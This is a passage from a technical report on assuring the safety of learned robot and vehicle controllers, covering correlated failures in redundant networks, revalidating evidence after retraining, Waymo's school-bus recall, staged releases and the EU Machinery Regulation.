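### Testing on withheld hazards

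The best way to find out whether a judge can recognise new hazards is to test it on hazards its designers have never seen. LIBERO-Safety partly did this by leaving its hardest tasks and semantic hazards out of the training data. But once a benchmark is public, developers can prepare for it, so an independent body would have to write new hazards for each round of tests.

Each hazard should have a safe counterpart, so that a robot can't do well by refusing everything. Tsai and colleagues suggest changing only whether moving the lamp would pull the pitcher, while keeping the request and the positions of both objects the same. A robot that moves the lamp in both cases, or refuses in both, has not understood the hazard.

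In such a test, by the rule of three, a judge that recognised all of 300 withheld hazards could still miss up to 1 percent of similar ones. It would have to recognise all of 3,000 to show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the figure for the protective stop. A smaller test could still show whether judges generalise. If a judge recognised 95 percent of published hazards but only 60 percent of withheld ones, it would mostly have learned the published list. If the two rates were about equal, the case for relying on learned judges would be much stronger.

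The testers can only withhold hazards they have thought of, so they would also need reports of near misses from homes and workplaces where robots already operate, including cases where the robot did exactly what someone asked.

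## Do redundant learned components fail independently?

Separately trained networks mostly don't fail independently, so engineers can't calculate the failure probability of a redundant pair by multiplying the two individual probabilities. Classical fault tolerance relies on that multiplication to show that two fairly reliable parts make a very reliable system. If one judge misses some hazards, a second judge may miss many of the same ones.

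### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two channels each fail on one demand in 10,000. If they fail independently, both fail together on one demand in 100 million (10⁻⁸). But if 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, these shared causes make both fail on one demand in 200,000 (0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁶), which is 500 times the rate for independent failures.

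The shared fraction also determines which improvements are worth making. Making both channels ten times more reliable would cut joint failures 100-fold if the channels were independent, but only tenfold here. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, whereas halving the shared fraction would halve the joint failures. But shared design flaws are much harder to find than wiring shared by two power supplies.

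### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

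In a million further tests, 23 versions succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 tests. Some pairs exceeded the rate expected from independence by far more. One version failed 936 times, and a version from the other university also failed on 325 of those tests, compared with about two if their failures were independent.

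Several students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied a single problem, and that several versions may still be more reliable than one.

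### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate work isn't enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions people might write that fail on input x. If developers pick two versions at random,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

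For example, suppose one demand in 500 is hard, and each version fails on 5 percent of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each version then fails on one demand in 10,000. Both fail on 0.002 × 0.05², or 5 × 10⁻⁶, of demands, as in the earlier example. Yet these versions share no component, and they fail independently on any particular hard demand. Their failures are correlated across all demands because both versions fail only on the hard ones.

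Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. For an assumed but plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, Eckhardt and Lee calculate that majority voting among five versions reduces failures about 100-fold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Reaching a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 versions, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

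### What separately trained networks get wrong together

Image classifiers also misclassify many of the same images. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained networks that differed in architecture, training method or data sample. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if two networks' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. Error consistency was about 0.7 whichever of these factors they changed.

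They also compared 11 existing models of very different kinds. Nearly all the models were right on 46.0 percent of the images, and nearly all were wrong on 11.5 percent. Without these two groups of images, error consistency often fell towards zero, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. (Some of the hard images had wrong labels, but too few to explain the result.)

Training data seem to affect whether redundant networks fail together more than architecture does. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that if two networks each fail at a small rate p, and their failures have correlation ρ, they fail together at a rate of about ρp + p². In pairs of networks that read handwritten letters, ρ was 0.71 when both learned from the same data and 0.58 when they learned from separate data. Changing the architecture or the starting weights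 made almost no difference. But the pairs with separate data were slightly less accurate on average, so both networks in a pair would have been wrong on about 6.5 percent of letters whether they shared data or not.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) likewise reports that changing the training images reduced shared errors more than changing the architecture. Changing the task can also help. Most classifiers learn to map an image directly to a label, whereas a generative classifier picks the label that would best account for the image. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that classifiers of the direct kind make errors similar to one another's, while generative classifiers make errors more like people's.

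Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors in a driving simulator. They added either more cameras, each feeding a copy of the same network, or different networks given the same image. The table gives the average share of objects that at least one detector got right and the average share that all of them got right, counting false detections as errors. The last three columns give a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1 for three ways of combining the detectors' results.

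| Setup | At least one right | All right | Keep every detection | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| One network, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Five networks, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

Five different networks covered more of each other's errors than five cameras did. Relatedness also mattered, since two detectors from the YOLO family covered about 85 percent between them, while the best pair of unrelated detectors covered 93 percent. But the figures in the first column apply only if the system always selects the correct detector. With real combination rules, the extra cameras made the output worse, partly because they viewed the objects from the side but were scored against the centre camera's view.

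### Two policies from one pretrained model

These studies cover classifiers and detectors, not whole VLA policies, but two VLA policies built on one pretrained model can fail together for an additional reason. Developers may leave the model's vision component unchanged and train only the parts that follow it. If this component produces the same internal values for a glass door and an open doorway, neither policy can learn to tell them apart. Training the vision component further can fix this, but only if the new data include glass doors.

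Suppose two redundant policies share a pretrained model that makes both fail on one demand in 20,000, and each policy's own training causes failures on another one in 20,000. Each policy then fails about once in 10,000 demands, and both fail together about once in 20,000, so adding the second policy only halves the failure rate.

Using models from different companies may not be enough either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would be 115. More than half of the pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same tests, counting only pairs in which both programs failed at least once. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through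 three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. People could easily make this mistake too, so the overlap may come from the problem rather than from shared training data.

### Voting on a motion

Egawa and Mariani describe redundancy with a voter as the option in TR 5469 for developers who have neither a backup controller nor known safe limits. Voting suits questions with one right answer, such as whether someone is standing in a doorway, but a robot often has several acceptable ways to move. If a robot approaches a pillar, one policy may steer left and another right. Either command would avoid the pillar, but the average of the two would send the robot into it. A third policy may tell the robot to wait, so that no two commands match. If the voter chooses again every tenth of a second, it may alternate between left and right until the robot hits the pillar.

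Voting can be difficult even when there is only one correct number. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, rounding differences made correct programs appear to fail. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers. The function reduced the precision of comparisons, which contributed to the shared mistake with cosines.

Developers can instead treat disagreement as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement, but a humanoid robot in mid-stride may not.

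### A laser scanner beside a camera network

Channels that work on different principles are more likely to find different inputs hard. Write θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) for the chance that each kind of channel fails on input x. Then

P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance can be zero or negative if the inputs that cause one channel to fail are easy for the other. A laser scanner measures distance from reflected light, and a few lines of logic can stop the robot when anything is too close. A carnival costume may confuse a camera network, but the person inside it still reflects the laser. The laser may pass straight through a glass door while the network detects the frame. Engineers can also check the scanner's logic by conventional methods.

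Different sensors can fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that redundancy works reasonably well against isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It can fail when software delays the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can also shift the positions the system calculates from sensor data, even when each sensor appears healthy.

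Suppose the network misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner misses one in 10,000, independently. Together they miss one person in 10 million. If a calibration fault also hides one person in a million from both, joint misses become 11 times as common. Designers can avoid part of this risk by letting the scanner stop the robot directly, rather than feeding both sensors into a single network whose mistakes affect both.

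A scanner can't recognise a semantic hazard such as a blanket on a heater, so both channels that look for such hazards will probably have to be learned. A person is less likely than a second network to share a network's errors, but can't review every movement of a robot. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that different image classifiers agree in their errors even more than people do. In *LAION-C* (2025), error consistency between people and models was 0.15 to 0.45.

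### Partial independence still helps

Supporters of redundancy reply that it is worthwhile even if channels share some failures. In the first example, the second channel still reduces failures from one in 10,000 demands to one in 200,000. This 20-fold reduction is larger than the step from one SIL to the next.

Ron and colleagues' results also support this view. They took the majority result from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed only about 0.3 times per million tests.

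*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the improvement expected under independence actually occurs. For the average failures here, this measure gives about two-thirds. That is a good reason to use three programs, but a manufacturer who assumed independence would still underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 400.

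Diversity also has drawbacks. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes two identical networks that learned to read digits from separate halves of a dataset. Together they got 99.57 percent right, against 99.56 percent for the better one alone. Training on the whole dataset gave 99.58 percent, so splitting it did not improve accuracy. Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make software versions more reliable but also more alike. The same could happen if developers retrain both networks on every difficult case the fleet encounters.

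### Measuring the overlap

Operators would settle much of the disagreement if they recorded each channel's output separately on machines in service and published how often each channel failed alone and how often both failed together. Crash totals aren't enough, because they don't show how often one channel caught the other's mistake.

By the rule of three, the warehouse fleet with 20,000 approaches a day would need 30 days without a joint failure to show a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁶. It would need 41 years to show the 10⁻⁸ expected if failures were independent. Assuming independence doesn't avoid this problem. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify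 assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need.

The shared fraction is easier to estimate. In 50 days the fleet would record a million approaches, and a camera network that misses one person in 10,000 would miss about 100. If the scanner also missed five of those 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the shared fraction would run from about 2 to 11 percent. That result would rule out independence and set a rough limit on the credit the manufacturer could claim for the second channel. As with the sensing claim in the safety case, though, the operator would need a source other than the two channels to find the people both had missed.

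## How long does safety evidence stay valid?

The warehouse fleet would need 50 days to estimate how often its scanner and camera network both miss the same person. If the company retrained the network every month, it would replace each version before the estimate was ready. Certification has the same problem, because a certificate covers a fixed design in a stated use, while developers retrain learned controllers, install them in new machines and use them in new buildings.

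These changes affect the evidence differently. New weights can change the machine's behaviour in any situation, including those where nobody wanted a change. A new environment changes the situations the controller meets but not the controller itself. If the controller learns during operation, its weights keep changing, so there is never a finished version to test.

### The cost of starting again

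Under the rule of three, demonstrating SIL 3 requires 30 million failure-free hours. If a manufacturer had to collect those hours again after each monthly update, it would need about 41,000 machines running continuously (30 million hours divided by the 730 hours in a month). With weekly updates, it would need nearly 180,000. In both cases, the evidence for each version would be complete only when the next version replaced it.

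A manufacturer could update less often, but then known faults would go unfixed for longer. It could also reuse all the old evidence for the new version, but Waymo's experience with school buses shows that this is risky.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A release dated 20 August then introduced a new hazard around school buses, as Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

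Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before.

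Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events, and Waymo replaced the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company reports 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA says the fleet drives two million miles a week, so the cars had probably driven about 15 million miles with the fault.

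Waymo then had to show that the fix worked in service. By January 2026 its cars had committed at least four more violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. One of the January incidents had a different cause. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped correctly and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

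In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the query came almost a year after the fix, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if the cars had improved. Outsiders can't calculate incident rates because NHTSA keeps the total count confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

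With better data, operators can renew evidence about a common situation in months, even if evidence about deaths takes years. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 3,000, a 36-week school year without a violation would show a violation rate below one in 36,000 encounters.

### Testing an update before and during release

A regression suite is a set of test situations that every new version must pass. Developers should compare each new version with the old one case by case, because a lower failure count can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 situations and the new one fails 80. The new version may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 30, and the safety team needs to examine those 30.

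Recorded drives have limited use in such a suite. If the new version brakes where the old one didn't, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, so the developers need a simulator. They also have to choose when each test ends, because a school-bus test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed Waymo's fault.

In a staged release, the manufacturer installs the update on a few machines first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots that run day and night. It runs the update on 100 of them for a week, then on 1,000 for a week, then on all of them. The table gives each week's chance of at least one incident for two possible faults.

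| Robots with the update | Robot-hours in the week | Fault causing one incident per 100,000 hours | Fault causing one incident per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,800 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 168,000 | 81% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1,680,000 | Over 99.9% | 15% |

The company would probably catch the more frequent fault before the full release. If it didn't, that fault would cause about 17 incidents in the first week after the full release. The company would almost certainly miss the rarer fault, although that fault alone would reach the maximum failure rate SIL 3 allows. Safety performance indicators help because they can track near misses, which are more common than injuries. Still, Waymo's August release was already in broad use when the first known school-bus event occurred.

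### Proofs and supervisors that outlast a policy

For small networks, a manufacturer can rerun the verification tool after retraining. Checking all 186 ACAS Xu properties would take at most six hours at the competition's limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Sometimes even the old proof still holds. The one-variable machine from the discussion of proofs follows dx/dt = x + u, and V = x²/2 falls from every starting state below 2. Suppose retraining changes the command u by at most 0.1 in any state. Then

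dV/dt ≤ −x² + 0.1|x| for |x| ≤ 1, and dV/dt ≤ |x|(|x| − 1.9) for |x| between 1 and 2

so V still falls whenever |x| is between 0.1 and 1.9. The machine no longer has to settle exactly at zero, but from any start below 1.9 it ends up within 0.1 of it. The developers only need to prove the bound on the change. A few thousand test inputs would not be enough, since the largest change may lie between them. For a vision-language-action model, neither the original proof nor the bound is within reach of current tools.

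When the supervisor is fixed, as in Simplex, the evidence for the supervisor and the backup controller stays valid after the policy is retrained, as long as the supervisor's assumptions don't depend on the policy. Some of those assumptions may depend on it without anyone noticing.

Retraining a policy can change the demand rate, for example. In the warehouse safety case, the policy needed the supervisor at most once a week, so the supervisor, scanner and brakes together were allowed to fail on about one demand in 6,000. If a retrained policy took corners more tightly and needed the supervisor once an hour, the same equipment would fail about once every eight months. The proof of the switching rule would still be correct, but the robot would fail 168 times as often as the safety case allows.

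A policy that stacks boxes higher can make the braking tests obsolete, because the robot may tip when it stops. A detector that reads the network's internal activations needs recalibrating after every retraining, because retraining changes the activations. This is a good reason to give the supervisor its own sensors.

Engineers can remove some of these dependencies by enforcing the assumption. For example, the supervisor could count its interventions and, after the third in a week, keep the robot stopped until someone has examined the policy. The developers can then base the safety case on at most three demands a week, whatever the policy does. A bad update would not invalidate the safety case, though the company would lose working time while the robot was stopped.

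### New buildings and new bodies

Evidence can also expire when the software stays the same. Waymo's 2026 recalls involved several hazards that depend on the surroundings. Its cars could slow but fail to stop for flooded lanes on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). They also drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Five months after the construction recall, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A street can flood or close overnight, so a car may meet these hazards on a route it has driven safely for months.

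Local details matter too. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met with the Austin school district after the first violations to review data on the buses' light patterns.

Developers can reuse safety records from an old site if they sorted them by situation. Suppose a robot fails on one approach in 10,000 at blind corners and one in a million elsewhere. If 1 percent of approaches in a warehouse happen at blind corners, the robot fails on about two approaches per million. If 10 percent do, it fails on about eleven per million. Developers can calculate this before moving the robot, provided each type of situation is equally dangerous in both buildings. If the first warehouse had no loading ramp, they can't use its records to estimate how often the robot will fail on one.

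Moving a learned controller to a new robot body raises a similar problem. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, uses one set of weights to control the humanoid Apollo 2, with either of two types of hand, and a fixed two-armed robot. Another version adapts to a new body with a few hours of data. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026) argues that when the weights move to a new body, the safety case "does not move at all", because engineers qualify a particular combination of motors, sensors and surroundings. Reichwein runs a company with patent applications in this field, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

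He is right about the physical evidence. Cutting the power can stop the fixed robot safely, but it would make the humanoid fall. Even changing the hand matters: if the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, a hand that adds 1 kg raises the energy of a collision by 25 percent at the same speed. The arm would have to move about 11 percent more slowly to compensate.

But "at all" is too strong. Whether a planner refuses to hand a knife to a baby depends mostly on the scene and the request, so tests of its refusals may well carry over to a different hand, with a smaller check on the new body. Reichwein says he would soften his view if the coming standard for balancing robots included a workable rule for revalidating a policy when the robot's body changes.

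### Learning during operation

Developers can usually avoid learning during operation by retraining offline on the robot's experience and releasing a tested version. (The online adaptation described earlier is different, because the network's weights stay fixed while it responds to a damaged motor.)

Developers can also prove in advance that everything the robot is allowed to learn is safe. For example, suppose the one-variable machine adjusts its own gain k, so that u = −kx up to the actuator's limit of 2. For any k between 1.5 and 3, V = x²/2 falls from every non-zero state with |x| below 2. Since the same V works for every permitted gain, the proof holds even while k is changing. This method suits a robot that tunes a few numbers, but it is much less practical for one that rewrites millions of weights, because the developers would have to describe a safe range for all of them together.

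### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law addresses both kinds of change, but one more clearly than the other. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation covers factory and warehouse robots but generally not cars or aircraft, which have their own laws.

An outside body must assess six categories of product before sale. According to the European Parliament's summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The list also includes machines with such systems built in. The definitions in Article 3 do not include self-evolving behaviour. On an ordinary reading, a safety component that keeps learning in service is covered, but a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes may not be.

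Under the regulation, a change to a machine already in use is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine.

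A customer who installs another company's policy on a robot could therefore legally become its manufacturer. The original manufacturer's monthly update would not be a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it. But the definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so the original assessment arguably has to cover them. A manufacturer can still plan an update without foreseeing its effects, as with Waymo's August release, although this regulation would not apply to Waymo's cars.

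In July 2026, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. AI safety components in machinery would have had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, but machinery is now in the group of products that mainly follow the rules for their own sector. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act where these cover the machinery requirements.

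Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this temporarily leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties. EUROGIP in effect replies that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right, but the general requirements give an assessor little help in deciding how much evidence to demand after retraining.

The amending law is stricter for AI systems that remain directly under the AI Act. Under the recitals published by the Council of the European Union (2026), developers can keep selling an existing high-risk system during a grace period only while its design stays unchanged, and any significant design change ends the exemption. The recital does not include a test for whether retraining is a significant change.

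### Independent monitoring of robot fleets

An operator can also collect evidence continuously, so that each version has its own record. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (August 2026) proposes an Independent Conformance Monitor for this purpose. The paper sets out eleven requirements, each with a test a third party can run. It is not peer reviewed and includes no empirical validation.

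It derives three constraints on such a monitor. One is that the monitor responds too slowly to be used in any reaction loop, so it can document a robot's behaviour but cannot replace the protective stop.

Calibration, rather than averaging, limits the smallest deviation the monitor can detect. If a speed sensor reads 2 percent low, for example, averaging a million readings removes the random noise but leaves the 2 percent error, so a robot measured at 1.5 m/s is moving at about 1.53 m/s.

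The remaining constraint is when the monitor learns what is normal. If it records a motor's current just after start-up, while cold grease makes the joint stiff, its alarm threshold may be set too high to catch a later fault. The log would then look like a healthy robot's. An assessor should therefore introduce a known fault from time to time and check that the monitor reports it.

Such a monitor could show which version was running when the behaviour changed, unlike a company's combined total of failures. It would not show before release that an update is safe.

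### How often updates introduce hazards

The disagreement depends largely on what share of updates introduce new hazardous behaviour, and nobody has published that figure. If one update in 100 does, a manufacturer that releases updates monthly would face the problem about once every eight years, and regression tests with a staged release might be reasonable. If one in ten does, the problem would occur more than once a year, and assessors would have good reason to demand new evidence for every function an update could affect.

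One manufacturer can't measure the share of updates that introduce a new hazard if that share is low. Sixty monthly updates would take five years, and even if none introduced a hazard, the share could still be as high as 5 percent. If fifty manufacturers pooled their records, they would have 600 updates in a year, enough to lower that upper limit to 0.5 percent if none introduced a hazard.

Recall reports are a start, but they cover only the hazards that someone found and reported, and they don't give the number of releases that caused no trouble. A useful register would list every release, including the harmless ones, with what changed and how long the version ran. For each new hazard, it would record whether the problem was found through regression tests, staged release, monitoring in service or a report from an outsider. Waymo's entry would show that the company found the first known school-bus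 event through its own monitoring, a month after the release date.
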